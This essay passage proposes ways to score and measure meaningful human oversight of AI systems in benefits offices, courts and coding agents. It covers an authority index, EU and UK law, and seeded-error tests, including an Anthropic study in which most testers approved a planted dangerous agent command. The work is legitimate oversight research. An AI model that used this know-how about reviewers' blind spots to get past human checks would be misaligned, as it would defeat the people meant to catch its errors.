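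There seems to be no standard index for posts in which a human decides after AI has prepared the decision. Lawyers and ethicists often call for "meaningful human control", but *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that the phrase has no universally accepted definition. The nearest index, in *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026), has 36 items on how a firm organises work around AI, including who has the authority to decide. However, it scores whole firms rather than individual posts and still needs testing in the field. Espinal Maya also reviewed 120 papers and found direct evidence on decision authority in only 14.

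*The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) addresses the gap between law and practice more directly. Shariff proposes a coefficient for how far an organisation's documented authority differs from the authority people exercise. It would be estimated from decision logs, an analysis of who influences whom, and structured questions to staff. The pilot study has not yet taken place.

### Six items, scored from 0 to 4

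The scheme below is a new, untested proposal. It borrows Shugart and Carey's graded scale. It scores each power separately because, as *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) points out, authority is specific to each action. A reviewer, for example, may have the right to point out a problem but not to stop the work.

| Item | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
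| Set the agenda | Holder picks the cases and the options | System proposes both, holder can change either | Holder controls cases or options, not both | Holder can only request changes | No say |
| See the evidence | Whole file, reasons for the recommendation, and power to gather more | Whole file and reasons | Whole file or reasons, not both | A summary, or help in reading the output | Recommendation only |
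| Approve | Nothing takes effect without the holder's signature | Another person may sign instead | Only some decisions need a signature | Decision takes effect unless the holder objects in time | No approval needed |
| Override | Holder can substitute any lawful decision | Holder must give written reasons | Some or all changes need another person's consent | Holder can only delay the decision or send it back | None |
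| Suspend the system | For everyone, until the holder restarts it | For everyone, but others can restart it | In the holder's own cases | Holder can only ask someone else to stop it | None |
| Choose or replace the system | Alone | With another person's approval | As one vote among several | Holder must be consulted | No say |

Most of the items correspond to a power of heads of state. Setting the agenda resembles the right to introduce bills, and approving resembles royal assent. Suspending and replacing the system resemble dismissing and appointing ministers. Approving and overriding need separate scores because an officer who can refuse to sign but cannot write a different decision can block a payment but cannot grant one the system has denied.

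As with constitutions, the coder applies every clause that limits a power. If the staff manual lets officers override a draft but the software has no button for it, the manual determines the formal score, and the missing button lowers the score for practice.

Each post also needs its own scores. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes three layers of oversight for a system that evaluates applicants. The staff who handle applications can ignore the system's evaluation and judge an applicant themselves. A second group can send warnings and stop the system, and a compliance group can do both and suggest fixes. A coder who credited one "human overseer" with all these powers would repeat the problem of indices that credit "the executive" with powers split between a president and a prime minister.

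### A benefits officer's post

The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a guide to applying the EU's AI Act, gives a suitable example. An AI system analyses whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit, for how long and how much, and makes a recommendation to a case handler. Suppose that the office using this system has a manual with the following invented rules:

- The system puts applications in order, and officers must take the next one, but they may consider any outcome that benefits law allows.
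- Officers see the whole file and the reasons for the recommendation. Only a separate investigations unit may ask for new evidence.
- Section 4 makes every decision depend on an officer's signature. Section 31 adds that a draft takes effect after five working days if nobody has signed or rejected it.
- Section 5 lets officers replace a draft with their own decision. Section 22 requires a team leader's consent for any change that raises a payment.
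- Officers may set the system aside in a single case, but only the head of the office can switch it off.
- The ministry buys the system without consulting officers.

| Item | Sections 22 and 31 ignored | Sections 22 and 31 applied |
|---|---|---|
| Set the agenda | 2 | 2 |
| See the evidence | 3 | 3 |
| Approve | 4 | 1 |
| Override | 4 | 2 |
| Suspend the system | 2 | 2 |
| Choose or replace the system | 0 | 0 |
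| **Total out of 24** | **15** | **10** |

The two later sections limit the officer's power, as a countersignature clause limits a president's. A reader who stopped at section 5 would give the officer a normalised score of 0.63, while the whole manual supports 0.42. These totals have the same drawbacks as totals for presidents, so it is better to report the six scores separately.

Section 22 lets an officer acting alone cut a payment but not raise one, so it protects applicants from draft awards that are too low less than it protects taxpayers from ones that are too high. Even the separate score of 2 for overriding doesn't show this difference, so a careful coder would add a note.

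### What European and British law requires

The AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" AI systems, and the Commission's guide classes the unemployment-benefit system as one. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the rule on human oversight, which requires that the people assigned to oversee a system be able to understand its limits, watch for their own over-reliance on it and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any situation, and to stop the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) sums up the duty as requiring a human who is able to override the system, not just present.

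On the six items, Article 14 scores 0 for setting the agenda, because it does not cover which cases or options people see. It scores 1 for evidence, because overseers get help reading the output but have no right to the whole file. For approval, it scores 0 in benefits decisions. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. It scores 3 for suspension, because overseers can stop the system but the article does not settle who may restart it. It scores 0 for choosing the system.

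Overriding scores between 2 and 4, rather than a clear 4, because the score depends on how one reads two limits. Overseers must have these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article concerns how the provider supplies the system, not what an employer lets an officer do with it. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that organisations using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but the officer may not be one of those people. Neither article clearly forbids a rule like section 22. If a system turns out to present a risk, Article 26 requires the organisation to suspend its use.

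None of this binds the benefits office yet. Article 14 itself is unchanged in the consolidated text of July 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. The high-risk rules for uses such as benefits now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. A coder scoring the law in force in December 2026 should therefore give the officer no points from Article 14.

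The Commission's guide exempts a system that only summarises medical reports for a case handler, because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. If the handler reads only the summary, that reason no longer holds, and whoever designed the summariser has considerable influence over the decision.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already protects the applicant, but it gives the officer no powers. It bars decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that rest solely on automated processing, unless they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards permits them, or the person explicitly consents. Section 31 of the invented manual conflicts with this rule when a draft refusing a benefit takes effect because nobody signed it. No human took part in that decision, so the office needs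 a law that permits it to be automatic.

The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a compromise text among member states appeared to have dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Parliament should settle its own position in February. The existing Article 22 stands until Parliament and the member states agree on a law.

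An officer who signs every draft unread is a harder case, because a human does formally take the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar situation in December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

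This judgment complicates a method that scores the text first and practice afterwards, because the legal status of a recommendation now depends partly on how people use it. The simplest solution is to keep the manual's scores unchanged and record separately whether officers rely on the system heavily enough for the judgment to apply. The court set no percentage for "strongly". The case also involved two separate companies, so it is less certain how far the judgment covers a recommendation that passes from a computer to an officer in the same authority.

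In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a legal test for real human involvement in a decision. It replaced Article 22 in British law, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations about particular cases.

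The British test makes it harder to pass off an empty signature as a human decision, but the consequences of failing it are milder. A solely automated decision is generally lawful if the person is told about it and can comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British office could therefore drop the signature on a routine claim and offer a review afterwards, which would lower the score for approval from 4 to 0. This would be harder for disability benefits, because stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

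### Why the right to decide may not be enough

In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole published a model that explains how a person can keep the right to decide but lose control of the decision. They call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control *real authority*. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the better information.

In the model, a boss and a subordinate must choose a project. An informed boss chooses the one he or she prefers. Because some projects would be disastrous, an uninformed boss will not pick one at random, but will accept the subordinate's proposal if their interests are close enough for this to be better than doing nothing.

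The same reasoning works for an officer and an AI system. Let *E* be the probability that the officer learns enough about a case to judge it, and *e* the probability that the system has enough information to make a recommendation. Let *α* be the chance that this recommendation matches what an informed officer would decide, and *B* the value of a correct decision. If neither is informed, the case stays undecided and is worth nothing. The expected value of a case is

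*V* = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

Suppose *B* is 100 and *e* and *α* are both 0.9. An officer learns enough 80% of the time with an hour per case and 10% of the time with five minutes.

| | One hour per case | Five minutes per case |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's own judgement settles the case | 80% | 10% |
| System's recommendation settles the case | 18% | 81% |
| Case stays undecided | 2% | 9% |
| Expected value | 96.2 | 82.9 |

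The officer has the same right to decide in both columns, so the six scores would be identical even though real authority has moved almost entirely to the system.

The officer may also be behaving sensibly. Raising *E* from 0.1 to 0.8 adds 13.3 to the value of a case but takes 55 more minutes, and if that time would add more value elsewhere, the officer should follow the recommendation. The officer has less reason to study the file when the system is better, because each unit of *E* adds *B*(1 − *eα*), which is 19 here but would be 55 if *e* were only 0.5.

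This goes wrong when the officer overestimates the system. If *α* is 0.5, the extra 55 minutes are worth 38.5, but an officer who believes it is 0.9 will value them at 13.3. Officers who rarely study a file are unlikely to discover their mistake.

In Aghion and Tirole's original model, the boss has a reason not to check too closely, because subordinates who expect the boss to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects. That reason mostly disappears with an ordinary AI system, which does not prepare worse drafts after an officer rejects one.

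Several papers from 2026 apply the distinction between formal and actual power to AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even if managers still give final approval. This is why the agenda is scored separately, because an officer who can reject any of three proposed awards has little control if the right award is not among them.

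*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) instead treats the AI as a member of the organisation. A statistical rule continually adjusts the AI's authority as evidence about its performance comes in. In such an organisation, formal authority could change from week to week, so a coder would have to score the adjustment rule as well as the current division of powers.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) draws on the same distinction but, more cautiously, does not offer its model as a theory of how authority moves from people to AI. It argues that the consequences for authority depend on who can evaluate outputs, recognise exceptions and bear responsibility. Espinal Maya uses the terms loosely, linking an AI's superior information to *formal* authority, whereas in Aghion and Tirole's model better information confers real authority. Researchers who borrow items from that index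 should check whether each one measures formal or real authority.

### Where the comparison with heads of state fails

A monarch and a benefits officer can both have a full right to refuse and never use it, but for different reasons. The monarch has advisers and time to read the bill, and may well disagree with it, but usually assents by convention. An officer who has to sign 100 drafts in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has four and a half minutes for each, and may be willing to refuse but unable to tell which drafts are wrong.

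If a Scandinavian monarch's unused power to refuse laws is a problem, the remedy is to change the constitution, as Sweden did in 1974. More time and better briefings would not make the monarch start using that power. The officer already has the right to disagree, so changing the manual would do little. The officer needs fewer cases, the whole file and enough training to spot a mistake.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases that contain known errors and showing them the system's confidence and limits when they make the decision. It also recommends that overriding the system should not harm their careers where managers count completed cases. That risk makes the contrast with monarchs less sharp, because an officer who knows that a draft is wrong but signs it to meet a target is abstaining under social pressure, as a monarch does. The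 officer's pressure comes from a manager rather than a democratic norm, so the remedy is to change the target.

Information and expertise may not be enough either. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians checked scans for torn knee ligaments. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Zheng and colleagues add that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI. Aghion and Tirole's model does not cover this problem, because its decision maker defers only when uninformed.

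A minister who countersigns takes responsibility for a decision that ministers really made, whereas an officer who signs takes responsibility for a decision they may have had little influence on. Zheng and colleagues warn that people in this position may be blamed for outcomes they could not meaningfully control.

A monarch's unused power goes to ministers whom parliament can remove, but an officer's goes to the people who designed, configured and bought the AI system, and an applicant may not even know who they are. This makes the gap between formal and actual power harder to defend than in a ceremonial monarchy, although the gap isn't always harmful. If the system's recommendations are better than the officers' own judgements, pressing officers to disagree more often would produce worse decisions. An office that cannot give its officers time to read the files might do better to stop requiring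 their signature, where the law permits, and let applicants appeal to an official who has the time.

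## Measuring what the human role changes

Whether an office should keep requiring its officers' signatures depends on what the officers change. The post's formal score does not measure this, so researchers need records of what officers do with an AI system's recommendations and, if possible, a test that includes some deliberately wrong recommendations.

Many organisations count on people to catch an AI system's mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) in use across 26 fields. People were the main check on the results in 74% of them.

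### Four measures

The table lists four ways to measure what a human role changes, from weakest to strongest.

| Measure | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate: share of recommendations that the human changes or rejects | Every recommendation and the decision that followed | Does not show whether the changes were right |
| Time spent and evidence opened | Time stamps and a log of the documents each officer opened | An officer can open a file without understanding it |
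| Catch rate: share of seeded errors that the human catches | Deliberately wrong recommendations with known right answers | Planted errors may differ from real ones |
| Share of outcomes that would differ if every recommendation took effect automatically | Original recommendations, final outcomes and, ideally, some offices without review | Hard to arrange, and sometimes illegal |

Most offices could already compute an override rate, because their software stores both the drafts and the decisions. But this rate has the same weakness as a count of vetoes. A rate of 2% could come from careful officers with an excellent system, or from officers who sign everything except drafts that look absurd.

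Time and evidence logs can at least show that a real review was impossible. An officer who signs after ten seconds without opening the medical report has not weighed it. For AI agents, the log should also record whether the reviewer looked at the intermediate steps, since *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably find an agent's errors by checking only its final output. A long delay before signing proves less than a short one, because the officer may have spent the time on something else.

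Seeded errors test whether the officer notices a mistake and acts on it. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for more than twenty years. Software called threat image projection adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, records whether the screener reacts, and then reveals that the threat was fake. Most screeners never see a real bomb, so counting the bombs they find would not measure how well they search.

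A benefits office could take closed cases with known answers, plant an error in each draft, such as a missing dependent child, and put the drafts in the officers' queues. The software would have to intercept these decisions so that no payment followed. The planted errors should resemble the system's real mistakes and be about as rare, because people search less carefully when they seldom find anything. This makes the test slow, since an officer who signs 100 drafts a day, one of them with a planted error, would take 50 working days to produce 50 results.

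The last measure compares what happened to applicants with what would have happened if the office had approved every recommendation automatically. It differs slightly from the override rate because team leaders reverse some overrides, and officers change some outcomes without overriding anything, for instance by asking for a missing payslip before the system writes its draft. The drafts might also get worse if nobody reviewed them. To find out, a researcher would have to let some randomly chosen offices run without review for several months, which data protection law may forbid.

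### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose two benefits offices each handle 1,000 cases with the same AI system. In each office, the system makes 50 wrong recommendations, and officers override 20 recommendations, some right and some wrong. In Office A, 18 of the overrides correct a wrong recommendation, and the other two replace a correct recommendation with a wrong decision. In Office B, two of the overrides correct a wrong recommendation, and the other 18 replace a correct one with a wrong decision.

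| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 18 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Catch rate | 36% | 4% |
| Wrong overrides | 2 | 18 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 34 | 66 |
| Outcomes that differ from automatic approval | 2% | 2% |

Automatic approval would have produced 50 wrong decisions in each office. Review prevents 16 of them in Office A but adds 16 others in Office B, where applicants would be better off if the officers signed everything unread. The override rate doesn't show this difference, and neither does the share of outcomes that differ from automatic approval, which is also 2% in both offices. Even that share is useful only if the researcher separates changes for the better from changes for the worse.

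Office B's two catches may just be luck. Officers who picked 20 of the 1,000 drafts at random would pick one wrong draft on average, and two or more about a quarter of the time. One way to correct for luck is to take the officers' catch rate and subtract the share of correct drafts that they override. Office A then scores 36.0 − 0.2 = 35.8 percentage points and Office B scores 4.0 − 1.9 = 2.1. Officers who override at random will average zero, however many drafts they override.

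In practice an office does not know which 50 recommendations are wrong, so it has to plant errors and estimate the catch rate from those. With 50 planted errors, the 95% interval is about 24% to 50% for Office A and about 1% to 13% for Office B. That is precise enough to tell these two offices apart, but not to rank offices whose catch rates differ by a few percentage points.

Computing a gap also requires a formal score on the same scale. Suppose officers in both offices are allowed to replace any draft with any lawful decision, which scores 4 out of 4 for overriding, or 1 after rescaling. They are then entitled to correct all 50 wrong drafts, so their entitlement is also 1 as a share of errors. The gap is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 in Office A and 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 in Office B.

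The scales match less closely when the rules limit the officer. An officer who needs a team leader's consent to raise a payment scores 2 out of 4 for overriding, or 0.50, but that is not the share of errors the officer is allowed to correct alone. If 30 of the 50 wrong drafts are too generous, that share is 0.60, which should be used instead of 0.50. Office A's gap would then be 0.24, if all 18 errors it caught were in drafts that were too generous.

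Some of the gap comes from the difficulty of the cases, since nobody catches every error. The office could estimate how much by giving a few officers the whole file and an hour per case. If they caught 40 of the 50 errors, difficulty would account for 0.20 of Office A's gap of 0.64, and working conditions for the other 0.44.

A low catch rate also does not show whether officers miss errors or notice them and sign anyway. Suppose Office A's officers noticed errors in 24 of the 50 wrong drafts (48%) but signed six of those to meet a target. They stopped the other 18, which is 75% of the drafts they knew were wrong and 36% of all the wrong drafts. Interviews after the test could distinguish the errors officers missed from those they let through. More training would help only with the errors they missed.

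### What reviewers catch

The largest recent test with a planted error comes from Anthropic, whose AI agent Claude Code writes and runs software on a user's computer. The agent can ask the user for permission before each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval. The same people, with the same formal right to refuse, therefore override the agent 3% or 39% of the time, depending on what it asks them to approve.

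To see whether the approvals were careful, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

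Auto mode, an automatic check that Anthropic built, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six commands that auto mode let through, so also requiring their approval would have changed only 0.6% of the outcomes.

These results justify some distrust of routine approvals, but they may exaggerate the problem. The testers had nothing to lose from a mistake in the test environment, and people protecting their own files might check more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product and used the results to explain why it was making automatic checking the default on several of its plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

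Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, found that the share of sessions in which users approve everything automatically rises from about 20% among new users to over 40% among experienced ones. Yet experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. Counting only rejected requests would therefore overstate the decline in human control, because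 it would miss these interruptions.

Programmers did better than Anthropic's testers in the experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). Thirty-six people each completed six programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that automatic checks detected in two, and contained an error that the checks missed in two. Participants were warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 missed errors for which results were available.

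Participants' confidence was almost useless for telling whether they had caught a hidden error. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. If an office asks its officers whether they review drafts properly, those who don't will probably still say they do.

Time spent on the task was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair. Typing would have been a misleading measure of effort, because people typed for a smaller share of the time when they found the error, possibly because they were reading. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish careful reviews from careless ones.

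Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, frequent fake threats and planted drafts may keep people alert as well as test them.

Participants fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first half of the experiment and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice could explain some of the improvement, since every participant received the feedback. But *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites other evidence that people get better at judging AI advice when they learn the right answer after each case. Benefits officers seldom learn it, because most applicants who receive a wrong decision never appeal.

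Skill in the subject mattered more than familiarity with the tool. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference. Training an office's staff only to operate the software may therefore do little to help them catch errors.

In a simulation of the American food benefits programme SNAP, better human review can help as much as a better AI system. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) assumes that an AI system flags payment errors and that reviewers then try to correct them. When reviewers correct 60% of the real errors that the system flags, 17 jurisdictions reach the target for payment errors. The number rises to 21 if reviewers correct all of those errors, or if the system improves until it flags every error it is able to detect. With either improvement, it rises to 27 if staff also check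 cases that the system has not flagged.

A catch rate also depends on both the people and the system, so it may not carry over when the office buys new software. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

### Judges and civil servants

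The best evidence on real decisions comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) presented the trial as the first real-world experiment of its kind. The latest analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), still uses interim data, covering 1,891 first arrests.

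The formula produced a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it in only a randomly chosen half. Researchers can therefore use the other half to see how often the judge's decisions differed from recommendations the judge never saw. The percentages below are calculated from the counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues published.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
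| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 284 (30.1%) | 232 (24.5%) |
| Judge more lenient than the recommendation | 195 | 162 |
| Judge harsher than the recommendation | 89 | 70 |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Formula recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |

In the cases where the judge saw the recommendation, approving it automatically would have changed 24.5% of the decisions and raised the share of people facing cash bail from 26% to about 35%. By this measure, the judge had a great deal of actual power.

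Showing the judge the recommendations also had some influence, reducing disagreement with them by 5.6 percentage points. When the formula recommended bail, the judge required it in 52% of cases with the advice and 43% without it. When the formula recommended release, the judge required bail in 11% of cases with the advice and 15% without it. These shifts cancelled out, so the overall use of cash bail hardly changed, and someone who looked only at that total would have concluded that the judge ignored the advice.

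Judging whether the decisions improved is harder, because nobody can observe what people the judge did not release would have done if released. Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose each half of the trial contains 100 people, and the same unknown number in each would offend if released. Without the advice, the judge releases 72 people, of whom 12 offend and 60 do not. With it, the judge also releases 72, but 10 offend and 62 do not. The advice prevented two mistaken releases. It also spared two people unnecessary bail, because the number who would not have offended is the same in both halves and two more of them went free.

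In Dane County, the differences between the two halves were too small to distinguish from zero, so the advice did not measurably improve the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues could not observe automatic approval directly, but they calculated upper and lower bounds for its results. Always following the formula would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did. Whether this makes the judge better depends partly on how bad one considers unnecessary bail compared with a mistaken release. The data favour the judge if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad when the aim is to prevent missed court dates, or at least 0.35 times as bad when the aim is to prevent new violent crimes.

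The formula is also much simpler than current AI systems. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a large language model on the same cases, and it too made worse decisions than the judge. The strongest models of late 2026 may perform differently. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

Civil servants also follow algorithms less blindly than people often fear. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, participants evaluated teachers using several pieces of evidence and a prediction that contradicted that evidence. They relied on the prediction no more when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert.

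The second experiment found the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no special deference to algorithms, but it found no bias against minority teachers. It took place soon after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If that explains why they showed no bias, the result may not last.

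*‘Just like I thought’* tested a mock crime-prediction system with Dutch police officers and found a similar pattern. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. Such officers will catch errors that look wrong to them and miss errors that confirm their prejudices. A seeded-error test should therefore include both wrong drafts that fit common stereotypes and wrong drafts that contradict them, with a separate catch rate for each.

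Older research gives little reason to assume that a human and an AI system together will outperform either one alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) pooled many experiments and found that, on average, the combinations did better than humans alone but worse than the better of the two alone. AI systems have improved a great deal since then. As they continue to improve, they will more often outperform humans, which makes it harder for a human reviewer to add anything.

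### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that these policies can do harm even if every official obeys them. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals that require or recommend a human check on government algorithms. These policies depend on people being able to tell good recommendations from bad ones, but most of the research Green reviews suggests that they can't. People follow wrong advice and reject correct advice, and explanations often make them trust the algorithm more even when it is wrong. When London police tried out live facial recognition, officers judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

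Green adds that if the check does not work, requiring it gives governments an excuse to use systems that they would otherwise have to fix or abandon. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that may not change any. Oversight rules also move the blame from the leaders who chose a system to frontline staff with little power over it.

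Green acknowledges contrary evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool helps staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that staff were able to override many of the tool's wrong scores. This was in effect an unplanned seeded-error test, with experienced staff and real families.

The Dane County results are also a partial reply to Green, who cites several places where judges overrode recommendations mainly to lock more people up. In Dane County, 162 of the judge's 232 departures were towards leniency, and automatically approving the recommendations would have led to more unnecessary bail. However, the judge was no better at correcting the formula when its advice was visible, which supports Green's doubts about giving judges such advice at all.

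Another reply is to design better oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* proposes that frontline staff report their interventions to a second group, which can stop the system altogether. Repeated overrides would lead to a repair, and the blame would not rest only on whoever signed the last decision. But the second group learns only about the errors that frontline staff notice, which will be very few if staff catch 4% of them.

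Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too sweeping. In the studies above, people caught between 5% and 57% of planted errors, depending on how long they had been working and how much they knew. Green's practical proposal holds up better. Before using a system, agencies would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human check works, and obtain public approval. A catch rate from a seeded-error test is the kind of evidence they would need.

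### Overriding to look busy

If managers watch the override rate, officers can raise it by changing drafts that were fine. They may have a legal incentive to do so, because European and British guidance that Green cites warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. An office worried about this could set a quota for disagreement, which would make it resemble Office B.

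Subtracting the rate of wrong overrides from the catch rate makes the score hard to manipulate, since pointless overrides lower it. Officers can inflate time logs simply by leaving a file open. They may still raise their corrected catch rate by learning to recognise the planted drafts, just as baggage screeners may learn to recognise fake bombs, so the office has to keep making new drafts.

### When the system chooses the options

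Suppose an AI system offers an officer three possible awards for each of 1,000 applicants, and the right award is missing from the list in 100 cases. The officer always picks the best award on the list and catches every planted error in the system's ranking. The override rate is zero and the catch rate is 100%, but 100 people still get the wrong amount. Comparing the officer with automatic approval of the system's first choice would be even worse, because the officer would look good just for choosing well from a bad list.

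Zheng and colleagues write that approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or refer the recommendation. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, traces the problem to how a system defines its task. For example, once a system turns an applicant's need into a predicted cost, officers may argue about the cost without asking whether it was the right thing to predict. Neither work tests how often this happens.

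An office can use the Dane County design to measure part of it. The office gives a random sample of cases to officers who see the original documents but no options, and compares their decisions with those of officers who see the list of options. Two people often disagree about the same file, so the researcher should have two officers decide each sampled case without the list, and attribute to the system only the disagreement beyond that between those two officers.

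Records of who proposed each idea can also help. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) logged this for people and AI agents who ran X-ray experiments together. The human proposed 21% to 24% of the ideas but made the first decision on 40% to 47% of them. The human's part would therefore look about twice as large if measured by decisions rather than proposals.

Information can also disappear before it reaches the person who decides. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes how an analyst's warning may be lost when an AI system summarises the analysis and a manager shortens the summary, even though nobody makes an obvious mistake. Hill's theory is untested, but an office could test it by placing a known caveat in a source document and checking whether it is still there at the time of signing.

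The four measures cannot detect influence that is already in the original documents. If the application form includes only the questions that the system needs, officers with and without the list will miss the same facts. Interviewing a sample of applicants without the form might reveal some of these facts, but it would be expensive.

### When the right to refuse deters

An officer who almost never rejects a draft may still have influence if the people who build the system expect bad drafts to be rejected. A developer might fix an error before release because a refusal would be embarrassing or breach the contract. The same anticipated reaction makes rare vetoes misleading, though in that case a parliament adjusts rather than a supplier.

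The override rate, the time logs and the catch rate only measure how reviewers handle the drafts they receive, so they can't detect deterrence, where the possibility of refusal makes the drafts themselves better. The comparison with automatic approval might detect it, but only in its strong form, in which some offices stop reviewing. If an independent audit found that drafts then got worse in those offices but not in the others, the right to refuse had been improving the drafts. But suppliers usually sell the same system to every office, so any change in the drafts would affect all the offices, and the comparison would show no difference whether or not there had been deterrence.

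A ministry could instead end review in all offices at once and audit the drafts before and after, but it would have trouble separating the effect of ending review from the effects of other software changes made in the same months. The deterrent effect of an unused right to refuse therefore remains largely unknown. The catch rate gives a hint, since a supplier has little to fear from officers who miss 96% of its errors, unless newspapers report one of the few they catch.
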